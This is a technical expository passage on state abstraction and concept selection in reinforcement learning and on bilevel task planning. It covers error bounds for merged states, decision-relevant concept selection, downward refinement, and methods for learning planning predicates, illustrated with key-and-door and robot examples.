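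### Which merges are safe for planning

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier methods into five types by what merged states must share. The same researchers restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table lists the types from the strictest requirement to the loosest. Its last column concerns Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values by trial and error.

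| Merged states must share | Does planning find a best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions to abstract states | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action values | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but the estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The last row shows, surprisingly, that it is not enough for the same action to be best in all the merged states. A planner still has to work out which action is best, using values that merging has combined across those states.

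*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows this with two raw states, 0 and 1, and two actions, α and β. Only the immediate reward counts. In state 0, α earns 1/6 and β earns nothing. In state 1, α earns 1 and β earns 1/2. α is therefore better in both states, but it always leads to state 0, whereas β leads to each state half the time. When the two states are merged, the planner rates each action by its average reward when repeated. Repeating α keeps the agent in state 0, for an average of 1/6, while repeating β earns an average of 1/4, so the planner picks β, the worse action in both states. The error occurs because each action determines which states count in its own average. If the planner had weighted the two states equally for both actions, α would have averaged 7/12 and β 1/4.

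Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose state also includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. One action changes the colour and incurs a penalty that depends on the current colour. Preserving all the optimal action values therefore requires the colour and both coordinates, and the number of abstract states grows with d. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates. Preserving the best action alone requires only the horizontal coordinate and gives the smallest abstraction, but planning with it produces a worse policy.

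The three concepts in the key-and-door example pass the strictest test if every subtask counts as one turn. They fail it if each step of movement carries a small penalty, because they merge cells at different distances from the door. They then preserve only the best subtask, which is the unsafe type. This is harmless here because only one subtask makes progress at any time. If there were two keys on the floor, however, the agent could not tell from the concepts which was nearer.

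### How much an imperfect merge can cost

Exact matches are rare outside small examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore let states merge if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that an agent that follows the best abstract policy loses at most

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

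where V\*(s) is the best achievable value from state s and V(s) is what the agent gets.

The proof has three steps. First, an abstract action value is an average over merged states, so it can be off by up to ε. It also depends on the values of the next abstract states, which have errors of their own, so the total error can reach ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). Second, the planner may underrate the best action by that amount and overrate another by the same amount, so one bad choice can lose 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Third, the agent may make such a choice at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ) and gives a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)². The factor 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99, and the bound grows with its square.

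For a small case, imagine a cleaning robot that works in one of two rooms and never leaves it. In the carpeted room, vacuuming earns 0.52 a step and mopping 0.50. In the tiled room the figures are the other way round. The robot's concepts don't include the type of floor, so they merge the two rooms, and ε is 0.02. The robot has to pick one action for both. Suppose that it always vacuums. In the carpeted room it loses nothing, and in the tiled room it loses 0.02 at every step:

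| γ | Effective horizon | Actual loss in the tiled room | Bound | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 400 | 100 |

The actual loss grows in proportion to the horizon, while the bound grows with its square. In the bottom row, the bound is useless because it is 400 and the largest possible loss is 100. In general, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is only 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

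Some of this pessimism comes from the learning algorithm rather than the concepts. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2019) studies a version of Q-learning that starts with overly high estimates and lowers them with experience. Its eventual loss is of order ε per step, however long the task, and earlier work had shown that no algorithm can guarantee better. Many common algorithms can lose ε times the horizon at every step. The robot in the table has the lower rate of loss.

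Abel and colleagues also tested merging by action values in five small simulated tasks with γ = 0.95, where the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025. In Upworld, a grid where the agent should always move up, all cells in a row have the same action values, so merging reduces 40 states to 10 without lowering the policy's value. In a task with random transitions, the policy's value fell gradually as ε rose. In Taxi, where the agent drives passengers to their destinations, the value held steady until ε was between 0.02 and 0.025, then dropped sharply. The researchers attribute the drop to the task having a goal, because the agent earns nothing once merging removes something it needs to reach that goal. Most tasks that people would describe with concepts, such as fetching a key or clearing a shelf, also have a goal.

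Merging states by their optimal action values is circular, because planning is supposed to find those values. Merging states by similar rewards and transitions avoids this problem but gives a much weaker bound. For the 400-state grid with γ = 0.95, the bound is about 6 million times ε, compared with 800 times ε for merging by action values.

### Selecting concepts by their effect on decisions

People normally pick an agent's concepts by hand, train the agent, look at the results and try again. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use the theory above to automate the choice. They start with a bank of K yes-or-no concepts and keep at most k of them. For each pair of states, they compute the largest gap in action values:

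D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error of a list of concepts is the largest D among the pairs of states it merges, which is the ε in Abel's bound. The Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS) algorithm chooses the k concepts that minimize the sum of D over all merged pairs. It also requires the list to separate at least a fraction ρ of the state pairs with different best actions.

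The paper's small example has four states in a ring. States 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step, states 2 and 4 give none, and the agent can move either way or stay. The agent can use only one concept. The concept "even number" merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The states in each pair have the same action values, and the agent earns an average of 9.5. "Divisible by 3" separates state 3 from the rest but merges state 1, where the agent should stay, with states 2 and 4, where it should move. The average is then 9.1. The difference is small because the ring is so small that the agent soon reaches state 3 anyway.

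Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the list of k concepts with the smallest possible abstraction error. The proof assumes that ρ is 0 and that the program separates pairs strictly in order of D, worst first. Their experiments used a ρ of 0.75 and left out the ordering rule, which had lowered performance in one of the test environments, so the theorem does not cover the version they tested. Without the ordering rule, DRS can leave one very different pair merged if that lets it separate many mildly different ones. Abel's bound still applies to the resulting list, but with a larger ε.

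DRS also needs action values, which come from an agent that has already learned the task without concepts. If these values are off by up to δ, the abstraction error of the chosen list rises by at most 4δ. In a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, an agent trained for only 100,000 steps was good enough. Because DRS needs a trained agent first, it is much more useful for building a readable version of a working agent than for making a hard task easier.

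The tests covered five environments: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), the MiniGrid task, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the agent chooses insulin doses. In each, DRS kept a quarter of the candidate concepts. The tests compared it with choosing concepts at random, choosing those whose values varied most, and a greedy method that ranked concepts one at a time by how well they explained the action values. When every agent received the true concept values, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in the diabetes simulator, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but did poorly in Pong.

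When concepts were predicted from images, DRS or a variant that allows for detector errors performed best or nearly best in all four environments tested. These results are harder to interpret because the researchers passed on the detectors' scores without rounding them, which could allow leakage. The agents given true values could not benefit from leakage.

The variant is based on the probability that two states that differ in a concept still get different predictions. If a detector is right with probability δ and its errors are independent, this probability is δ² + (1 − δ)², which is about 0.91 for a detector with 95% accuracy but only 0.75 for one with 85%. Raman and colleagues also prove that no list of concepts is safe against badly placed errors. Getting the concepts wrong in a single state can merge the two states that most need to be kept apart, while hardly changing the average accuracy.

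The abstract reports that DRS "automatically recovers manually curated concept sets while matching or exceeding their performance". The comparison behind this claim involves no agent and uses the bird photographs that Koh used, for which earlier researchers had picked 112 of 312 concepts by hand. DRS chose the same 112, but so did the method that takes the concepts that vary most. With 80 concepts, the automatic methods came within 0.6% of the hand-picked list's performance. Classifying a bird is a single decision with no later consequences, so these results are weak evidence that DRS can match a person who knows a sequential task well. DRS's gains over the other automatic methods in CartPole and MiniGrid are better evidence for the rule.

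### Short lists and sufficient lists

In the key-and-door grid, removing the concept "key held" makes the states before and after the agent picks up the key look identical, because in both the door is shut and the agent is not at the goal. The best subtask is get-key in the first state and open-door in the second. An agent that always makes the same choice in both either keeps trying to open the door without a key or gets the key and then keeps trying to get it again, so its reward falls from 0.81 to 0. Yet the largest gap in action values between the two states is only 0.17, because Q\* is the value of an action when the agent acts perfectly afterward, whereas this agent repeats its mistake at every turn.

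An agent that chose between the two subtasks by tossing a coin would eventually succeed, with an expected reward of about 0.67. An agent with a memory could do better by recalling that it had already fetched the key. In both cases the displayed concepts would no longer explain the choice, because the first agent chooses at random and the second uses its memory as a hidden version of the missing concept.

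By contrast, "at goal" never affects a choice, since the task is over once it becomes true. A rule that selects concepts by their effect on decisions would drop it first, and an agent with a learned policy could act just as well without it. But a planner needs "at goal" to state what it is searching for. Decision relevance is therefore too narrow a test for a planner's vocabulary, which must also express the goals and preconditions in its operators.

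The number of concepts needed varies a lot. In CartPole, Raman and colleagues found that two concepts capped the reward at 38 out of 100, while three concepts with 95% accurate detectors allowed 77. In Pong, a quarter of the 228 candidate concepts is 57, well over the limit of 32 recommended in the photograph-labelling study. Many of these candidates are thresholds on positions and speeds.

An agent with many concepts may still depend on very few of them. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to a numbered concept and chooses its move from that concept. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo. When the researchers replaced its moves for one concept, which covered 15% of positions, with random legal moves, its win rate fell to 52%. The same change lowered the win rate by 7 to 9 points for each of three other concepts, and by less than 5 points for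 each of the remaining 60. These results do not justify deleting those 60, because the researchers removed concepts one at a time. The small losses could add up, and if two concepts can substitute for each other, removing either one alone would have little effect.

Besides being easier to read, a shorter list of concepts can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. In the analysis by Dong and colleagues, the experience needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of abstract states and doesn't depend on the number of raw states. Each extra yes-or-no concept can double the number of abstract states, although many combinations never occur in practice. For example, 200,000 steps of Pong produced only 1,951 combinations. When data are scarce, a coarse list can therefore perform better than a finer one, even if the finer one would do better with enough data. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh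 (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use statistical tests to choose between levels of detail on this basis. But *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out that without a bound on the loss, an agent using a small abstraction can end up arbitrarily worse off.

A list of concepts that is sufficient for one task may fail for another. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) gives an example in which a travel planner omits the view from its description of hotel rooms. The omission is harmless until a customer asks for a room overlooking the sea. In the theory, that request changes the rewards, and therefore the action values and which states can safely be merged. A list is sufficient for every task only if it separates every pair of raw states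 that some task might treat differently, and a list that detailed no longer reduces the number of states to plan over.

### Adding concepts on demand

A natural reply is that nobody needs the complete list at the start. An agent can begin with a few concepts and get more when it needs them. Rosas gives a rule for when to do this, based on a bound that splits the error in an agent's value estimates into two parts:

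error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures what the merging has lost. The agent should keep practicing until the learning error falls below the abstraction error, then move to a finer abstraction, because more practice would achieve little. In tests on small problems, this approach gave nearly optimal performance while discarding much of the information about states and actions. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026) describes a related method that splits some regions of the state space and merges others during learning, adding detail only where it improves performance.

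These methods produce finer groups of states, but the groups have no names. Someone still has to look at the states that a split separates and find a recognisable property that tells them apart. Programs can propose new predicates, but there may be no word for some useful distinctions.

The new concept also needs its own labels, because the old labels are identical for the states it has to separate. A team that has labelled 5,000 states must go back through them or label new ones. Labelling only the states where the old list failed, such as those with the door shut, would take less work, but the team wouldn't know how reliable the new detector was elsewhere. The team must also retrain f, which now has an extra input. The new concept gives a reader less to take in if it matters in only a few situations and the display shows it only in those.

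The agent also has to notice when a concept is missing. Without "key held", opening the door sometimes works and sometimes fails from what looks like the same state, and an abstract plan that includes this action may be impossible to carry out. A door that sticks at random would look the same, so the agent has to try the action many times and check whether the failures follow a pattern in the raw states. On a grid, this wastes a few turns. It is far more dangerous on a road, where a planner may be unable to tell a street with a cyclist from the same street without one, as in Motional's cyclist incident.

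## Searching for an abstract plan and carrying it out

A planner with an incomplete list of concepts can still be useful if it tests each abstract plan before relying on it. Bilevel planning does this with two nested searches. The outer search looks for a sequence of operators that leads to the goal, and the inner search looks for low-level actions that carry the sequence out. If the inner search fails, the outer one supplies a different sequence. The method comes from task and motion planning, a branch of robotics in which a robot must decide both what to do with objects and how to move its arm.

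### The algorithm

*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) gives a compact version of this method and uses it to test predicates that a program has invented. The method adds a controller and a sampler to each operator. The controller is a routine that moves the robot, such as Pick, and it needs numbers as well as objects, for instance the exact position and angle of the gripper. The sampler proposes those numbers at random from a distribution learned from demonstrations. The planner also needs a simulator that exactly predicts the raw state after each action.

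From a raw starting state x₀ and a goal, the planner works as follows:

1. It computes s₀, the abstract state of x₀.
2. It finds an abstract plan, a sequence of operators from s₀ to the goal. The operators also predict the abstract state after each step: s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. For the first step, it samples numbers for the controller and simulates the resulting action, which gives a new raw state x₁.
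4. It computes the abstract state of x₁ and compares it with s₁. If they match, it moves on to the next step. If they don't, it samples again, up to a fixed limit, and then goes back to the previous step and samples that one again.
5. If every step matches, it returns the actions. If it runs out of samples for the first step, it drops the abstract plan and asks the outer search for another, again up to a fixed limit.

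The outer search is A\*, which extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. A program derives the estimate from the operators, so nobody has to write one for each task. Silver and colleagues use an estimate called LM-cut, which finds sets of actions where every plan must use at least one action from each set. On the key-and-door grid, every plan needs get-key, open-door and go-to-goal, so the estimate at the start is 3, which is correct. A\* normally stops at the first plan it finds, but here it keeps going and produces plans one at a time, shortest first.

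### The key, with and without a crate

The grid has no gripper angles to sample, so suppose that the sampler for each step proposes a route. The first abstract plan is get-key, open-door, go-to-goal, and the inner search might go like this:

| Step | Sampled route | Expected abstract state | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| get-key | 9 moves to the key | key held | as expected |
| open-door | 6 moves, ending at the wall | key held, door open | key held |
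| open-door, second sample | 6 moves, ending at the door | key held, door open | as expected |
| go-to-goal | 10 moves through the door | key held, door open, at goal | as expected |

The planner discards the route that ended at the wall and returns the other 25 moves.

In a variant of this example, the key is at the end of a passage one cell wide, and a crate blocks the passage. The agent has an extra skill, carrying the crate to a storage cell. The matching operator, store-crate, requires that the crate is not yet in storage, and its effect is to make true a fourth concept, "crate stored". No concept represents the fact that the crate blocks the key, and the precondition of get-key includes nothing about crates.

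The outer search therefore starts with the same three-step plan, which fails at its first step. Every route that the sampler proposes is blocked by the crate, so the simulated abstract state still lacks "key held". With a limit of ten samples, the planner would drop the plan after ten mismatches, because it has no earlier step to go back to.

The next shortest plans have four steps, with store-crate as the first, second or third step. Only the plan that starts with store-crate works. An ordinary search would keep just one of the three, since they all lead to the same abstract state, and it might keep the wrong one. This search keeps them all, but they tie on length, so the planner may try the working one last. If it does, it simulates 20 more useless routes to the key, because it has no record that get-key failed. Without a store-crate operator, the outer search would find no other plan,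 and the planner would report failure even if some sequence of raw moves could clear the passage.

*Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Athalye and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot version of the problem. A simulated robot has to press several buttons, some out of reach, and no predicate records which ones it can reach. The first abstract plan is to press every button directly, which fails. A later plan is to pick up a stick and use it on the buttons. The first sample for that plan causes a collision, and the second succeeds.

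A planner can avoid repeating a failure by recording the cause. In *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer*, Srivastava, Fang and colleagues give the example of a gripper that has to pick up block b1 while block b2 is in the way. Their pick operator requires that nothing obstructs the movement, and the planner starts by assuming that nothing does. When it finds no collision-free path, it determines that b2 obstructs b1 and adds this fact. The next abstract plan moves b2 first. On the grid, adding that the crate obstructs the key would rule out get-key until after store-crate, so the planner would find the right abstract plan on its second try.

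The recorded cause isn't always useful. If the program identifies the table as the obstruction, the updated problem has no solution because the robot cannot move the table, so the program has to try a different gripper position. Computing every obstruction in advance is impractical. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that a flat world with ten points along each axis and five objects would need close to 50,000 such facts, and a PR2, a full-size research robot, would need about 10¹¹ for one arm and its base. The planner can also report an obstruction only if its vocabulary includes a predicate for one, so someone must have foreseen that kind of failure.

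### Downward refinement

This backtracking would be unnecessary if every abstract plan could be carried out. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) names this condition. A set of concepts and operators has the property if, whenever a task has a solution, every abstract plan for it can be turned into a sequence of low-level actions. The property either holds or doesn't, unlike the bounds on lost value in the theory of state abstraction, which vary by degree.

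Silver and colleagues state the condition for a single operator. In *every* raw state where the precondition holds, some choice of numbers for the controller must produce the abstract state that the operator predicts. If all the operators meet this condition, all abstract plans work, because each step ends in an abstract state that satisfies the next step's precondition, and the next step works from any raw state that matches that abstract state. Get-key does not meet this condition in the layout with the crate.

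Bilevel planners have a much weaker requirement. Silver and colleagues require only that each operator's prediction comes true for at least one raw state and one set of numbers that its sampler can propose. Get-key meets this requirement because it works when the passage is clear, and it would do so even if it worked in only one layout in a million. An abstract plan built from such operators may therefore fail, so the planner still has to test it.

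Robots usually violate the stronger condition because their concepts leave out geometry. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to put a pot on a particular burner. The plan looks complete if the robot moves to the pot, picks it up, carries it to the burner and puts it down. But if a kettle is already on the burner, there is no safe position for the pot, and the robot needs a different abstract plan that moves the kettle first.

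A designer could fix that case with a predicate such as "burner clear". The stick problem is harder to fix. To press a distant button, the robot has to hold the stick near its lower end, but the stick's holder may block that grip. A high grip and a low one both make Grasped(robot, stick) true. To restore the downward refinement property, the list of predicates would have to separate the grips that will later work from those that won't, for every arrangement of buttons, and few people would want to read such a list. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), which describes a widely used planner, notes that real planning problems rarely guarantee the property. The 1991 paper gives conditions that guarantee it and that a program can check quickly, but a set of operators that fails them may still have the property.

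### What failed refinements cost

A late failure takes much more computation than an early one. Suppose the crate is beyond the door and blocks the goal instead of the key. The first two steps of the plan succeed and the third always fails, so the planner keeps going back to the earlier steps. With ten samples per step, it simulates 10 routes to the key, 100 to the door and 1,000 to the goal, 1,110 in total, before it drops the plan. New routes to the key don't help because they all end in the same cell. The algorithm goes back in the same way in the stick example, where doing so is essential because a different grip in the first step can make the third step possible.

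If each abstract plan has an independent chance p of working, the planner tries 1/p plans on average. With p = 0.1, an average of nine plans fail before one works. Each failed plan requires simulating 1,110 routes, so the failures require about 10,000 in total. Silver and colleagues likewise expect failed refinements to take up most of the refinement time.

In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang analyse planners with several levels of detail. They use p for the chance that a plan at one level can be refined into a plan at the next, so the downward refinement property corresponds to p = 1. Their work began with tests of two early planners, where abstraction sometimes slowed the search because few abstract plans could be refined. In *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (1992), they reported that the model predicts large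 savings when p is very high and, surprisingly, when it is very low, but possibly none in between. A low p probably helps because bad plans fail one level down, before the planner has filled in much detail. A bilevel planner has only two levels, so it cannot reject bad plans with so little work.

Trying only one abstract plan would save time, and sometimes it is enough. Silver and colleagues tested this on four sets of 50 simulated robot tasks, allowing ten seconds per task. In three sets, a planner limited to its first abstract plan did almost as well as the full version. In the fourth, where a robot fastens parts with screwdrivers, hammers and wrenches, the limited planner solved 42.8% of the tasks, compared with 96.8% for the full version.

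The full version can also miss solutions, because it never returns to an abstract plan it has dropped. Suppose the sampler for the first step of the right plan succeeds one time in five. All ten samples fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the planner then drops that plan permanently. It therefore lacks probabilistic completeness, the guarantee that the chance of missing an existing solution falls to zero as running time grows.

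Other planners fix this by returning to dropped plans and taking more samples, but they may never stop if the task is impossible. Garrett and colleagues point out that the usual sampling methods for planning a robot's motion cannot show that no path exists. Exact methods can, but the problem is PSPACE-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. When a bilevel planner for a robot arm moves on to another abstract plan, it has usually run out of samples for the last one without proving it impossible.

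### Simulating first, or acting and replanning

When an agent refines the whole plan in a simulator, failures waste only computing time. In their study of skills, Silver and colleagues compared this approach with a network that imitates demonstrations directly. After 1,000 demonstrations, the planner solved between 83.6% and 99.4% of new tasks in four simulated environments, while the network solved between 0.2% and 23.8%. Both did worst in the button-pressing environment.

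The comparison favours the planner because the imitating network had no simulator. A fairer comparison is with networks that chose the next skill and had the same simulator and predicates as the planner. They did well in the two environments where the first abstract plan usually works, and worse in the other two, where the planner often needs a second. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from being able to try another abstract plan. All these results depend on a simulator that predicts every action exactly, which real robots don't have.

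An agent can also replan after acting, using what it observes. *Agent+P* (Ma, Xiao and Ye, 2025) does this for agents that operate phone apps. A program analyses the app's code and builds a graph of its screens, linking one screen to another when an action such as a tap leads there. A language model picks the screen that the user's request calls for, a classical planner finds the shortest path to it, and the phone agent follows written instructions for that path. The agent checks the screen after each action and updates the graph. If it reaches the end of the plan without achieving the goal, it plans again from the current screen.

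On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps, adding the planner raised the success rates of existing agents by up to 14.32% and cut the number of steps by 37.70%. The main tests used the apps where those agents failed most often, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

Replanning works when the concepts capture the unexpected change, as they do when a door swings shut. It doesn't help when the agent walks into the crate, because the agent observes that it still has no key, plans again from the same abstract state and gets the same plan every time. Agent+P could have a similar problem, because analysing an app's code can produce links that don't work in practice. Ma and colleagues describe three kinds of update to the graph, which correct the action on a link, add a link or add a screen. None of them removes a link, so the planner could choose a broken one repeatedly. Failures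 also happen in the real app, where an agent may be unable to undo a message it has sent.

### Learned policies at both levels

*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, May 2026) describes BISON, a system that replaces both searches with policies learned from demonstrations. The high-level policy is a list of rules in order of priority, and the agent follows the first rule whose conditions hold. A small neural network with fewer than 33,000 parameters turns the chosen abstract action and the robot's observations into motor commands. BISON uses concepts to represent the situation and choose the next step, but doesn't search over them while it runs.

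The predicates, the operators and the function that computes the abstract state are all inputs to BISON. From these, a program translates each demonstration into a sequence of operators and works backwards from the goal. If G is the set of facts that must be true after an action, the facts that must be true before it are

(G − A) ∪ P

where A is the set of facts that the action makes true and P is its precondition. The action must also not make anything in G false. On the grid, G starts as {at goal}. Go-to-goal makes this true and requires an open door, so the first rule is "if the door is open, go to the goal". Going back through open-door gives "if the key is held and the door is shut, open the door", and going back through get-key gives "if there is no key and the door is shut, get the key". The program then replaces particular objects with variables, so a rule learned from one block applies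 to any block.

Chen and colleagues tested BISON on four simulated robot-arm tasks extended from the MetaWorld benchmark. Each task has a version in which blocks may suddenly jump away from their goal positions. They trained BISON on 200 demonstrations per environment with three objects, and tested it with one to ten objects. The table gives BISON's average success rates.

| Task | What the arm has to do | Blocks stay put | Blocks may jump |
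|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Put each block on the location of its colour | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Factory | The same, but placing an original block makes a new one appear | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Colour | Put each block on a platform that colours it at random, then on the matching tray | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Gacha | Draw blocks of random colours from a box until every target colour is on its tray | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The overall average was 0.79, and BISON matched or beat all eight baselines in all but two environments. Two of the baselines were versions of SmolVLA, a model that turns images and written instructions into robot movements, and neither completed any task. That result is weak evidence about concepts, because SmolVLA had to work from images while the other methods received processed data such as object positions.

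A fairer comparison is with two graph neural networks that chose motor commands without using an abstract action. They learned from the same demonstrations, and their performance often dropped when there were more than six objects. The other four baselines kept BISON's motor network but replaced the rules with a planner, and two of these replanned when something unexpected happened. The best of them did worse on Colour and could not handle Gacha, where the contents of the box are unknown.

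BISON does much better on Colour when the blocks can jump, although that should be the harder version. The rules are the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the low level. Chen and colleagues attribute many of BISON's failures to the motor network reaching situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

Without the arm movements, the rules solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, while LAMA, an established planner, performed poorly with a few hundred. Chen and colleagues also prove that a finite set of demonstrations can yield rules that work for any number of objects. The proof requires that the agent can achieve the parts of the goal in any order without undoing parts already achieved, and that each part takes a limited number of steps. Building a tower doesn't meet the first requirement, because the bottom block has to be placed first.

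BISON is this fast because it does not search for alternatives. It assumes a version of the downward refinement property, in which some motor policy can always keep the agent in the current abstract state or move it to one that the rules allow. In the layout with the crate, the rule for a missing key would make the agent keep choosing get-key and push against the crate until it ran out of time, whereas a bilevel planner would eventually try store-crate.

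### What an observer can read from the plan

An abstract plan gives the order of the steps, what each step requires and what should be true after it. An observer can check each step's result while the agent works. If the agent has finished get-key but doesn't have the key, the observer knows that the plan went wrong at that step.

However, a finished plan may not record the reason for a step. In the layout with the crate, the plan that finally works is store-crate, get-key, open-door, go-to-goal. The first step is there because get-key failed in the simulator. But no later step requires "crate stored", and it isn't part of the goal, so someone who reads only the operators would conclude that the step is useless, like the unnecessary climb in STRIPS's plan for the light switch. A log of failed refinements would show that get-key failed ten times, but not that the crate caused the failures.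 Srivastava and colleagues' system supplies the missing reason as a fact that one object obstructs another.

The abstract plan also doesn't show the choices within each step. Grasped(robot, stick) doesn't specify where the robot holds the stick, although the grip determines which buttons the robot can press. The planner's check misses these choices too, because it compares only abstract states. For example, a route to the key that knocks over a vase passes the check if no concept covers the vase.

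BISON has only two rules for Blocks, which show when the agent will pick up or put down a block. Its rules for Gacha have nine levels of priority, and some have six variables. Chen and colleagues print a plain-language summary beside each set of rules, written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither the rules nor the summaries describe how the arm moves, and many of the failures occurred during those movements.

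## Learning which concepts to plan with

People chose the predicates for BISON and most of the other planners described so far, as they did for Shakey. Choosing predicates by hand takes expertise, because the right choice depends on what the agent can do and how its planner searches, and someone has to repeat the work for every new domain. Researchers have tried to automate the choice by deriving symbols from the agent's skills, compressing images into codes, searching for predicates that make planning fast, and asking a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). Each method can produce a vocabulary that a planner can use, but people can't always understand it, and even readable names are sometimes wrong.

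### Symbols derived from skills

To chain its skills, an agent needs to know where each one can start and where it can end. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) built a theory on this observation in *From Skills to Symbols*, where a symbol names a test that is true in some raw states and false in others. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) summarises an earlier version of their main result. Planning with a given set of skills requires one symbol per skill for the states in which it can start, plus whatever symbols the agent needs to work out the states in which it can end, and these symbols are also sufficient. A sequence of skills is feasible if every state in which one skill can end is a state in which the next can start.

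The simplest case is a skill that always ends in the same set of states, wherever it starts. With n such skills, the agent needs 2n symbols, so the three skills of the key-and-door grid need six. Get-key always ends with the agent on the key's cell, holding the key, with the door shut. Open-door can start from there, but go-to-goal can't. The agent can record this as a graph with an arrow from each skill to those that can follow it, then plan by finding a path along the arrows.

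This method handles the crate that blocked the key in the previous section. The hand-written concepts left out the blocked passage, so the planner discovered it only by failing. This method excludes states with a blocked passage from those in which get-key can start. Plans made with exact symbols have the downward refinement property, so the agent never has to return to the abstract search. Exact symbols are hard to get because working out every state in which a skill can end is intractable in general. Konidaris relies on two kinds of skill for which it is easy. The first is the kind in the grid example. The second sets some variables to fixed values and leaves the rest unchanged, which yields ordinary PDDL operators.

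The symbols are less helpful to a reader. "Get-key can start here" is an accurate name, but it combines several conditions into one test. Someone who sees that it is false learns that the agent can't fetch the key, but learns nothing about the crate. The symbols in Konidaris's own example look more readable, but the example is an illustration rather than an experiment, and Konidaris wrote the labels because the method supplies only the tests. In the example, a robot moves an apple between two boxes with five motor skills, and the first set of symbols includes "pregrasped", meaning that the gripper surrounds the apple. The robot then combines skills that often occur together and derives new symbols for the combined skills. After two rounds, only one skill remains, swap-apple, with two symbols, "apple in box 1" and "apple in box 2". The skills fully determine which symbols the agent needs,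 so a designer who wants clearer symbols has to change the skills.

### Codes learned from images

Latplan, which Asai and Fukunaga (2018) describe in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, starts from images instead of skills. It trains on pairs of pictures of a puzzle, taken before and after a legal move. A neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress each picture into a short code and to reconstruct the picture from it. Latplan forces every entry in the code to be 0 or 1, so a classical planner can treat the entries as true-or-false facts. Given pictures of the start and goal, the planner searches for a path between their codes. The network then turns each code on the path back into a picture.

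A person can view Latplan's plan as a series of pictures but can't interpret the codes behind them, because no entry in a code has a given meaning and one entry may depend on several parts of the picture at once. The pictures show which situations the plan passes through, but not what each move required or why an alternative would have failed. Latplan uses the codes to represent situations and search for plans, but they are of little use for explanation.

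Reconstruction is also a poor training objective for planning. Li, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, point out that it is easy to optimise but differs from what a planner needs. On the grid, leaving a key of only a few pixels out of the code adds little to the reconstruction error, even though no plan works without the key. Leaving out a large moving shadow adds a lot of error, although the shadow has no effect on any plan.

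### Predicates chosen to make planning fast

Silver and colleagues, whose bilevel planner appeared in the previous section, select predicates by estimating how long planning would take with them. Their program starts with 50 to 200 demonstrations and only the few predicates needed to state the goals. In Blocks, where a robot arm builds towers, these are On and OnTable. With only these two, the planner produces plans that stack blocks the robot hasn't picked up.

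The program generates new candidates from a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions. The basic expressions are the goal predicates and comparisons between one feature of one object and a constant, such as "this block's height is at most 0.5". The constants are fractions of the range seen in the demonstrations, in the order 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125 and so on. The program can negate an expression or apply it to all objects. For example, "no block is on this block" combines a negation with "for all blocks". The program lists the 200 simplest expressions, leaving out any that match an earlier one in every demonstrated state.

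The program also learns operators for each set of predicates it considers. It groups the demonstrated steps that used the same skill and changed the same facts. The facts that held before every step in a group become preconditions. If the robot picks up a purple object in one demonstration and a red one in another, neither colour becomes a precondition.

The obvious way to score a set would be to run the full planner with it, but that requires training several neural networks as samplers for each of the many sets. The program instead runs only the abstract search and estimates the chance that each abstract plan could be carried out:

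p = (1 − ε) · ε^|n − n\*|

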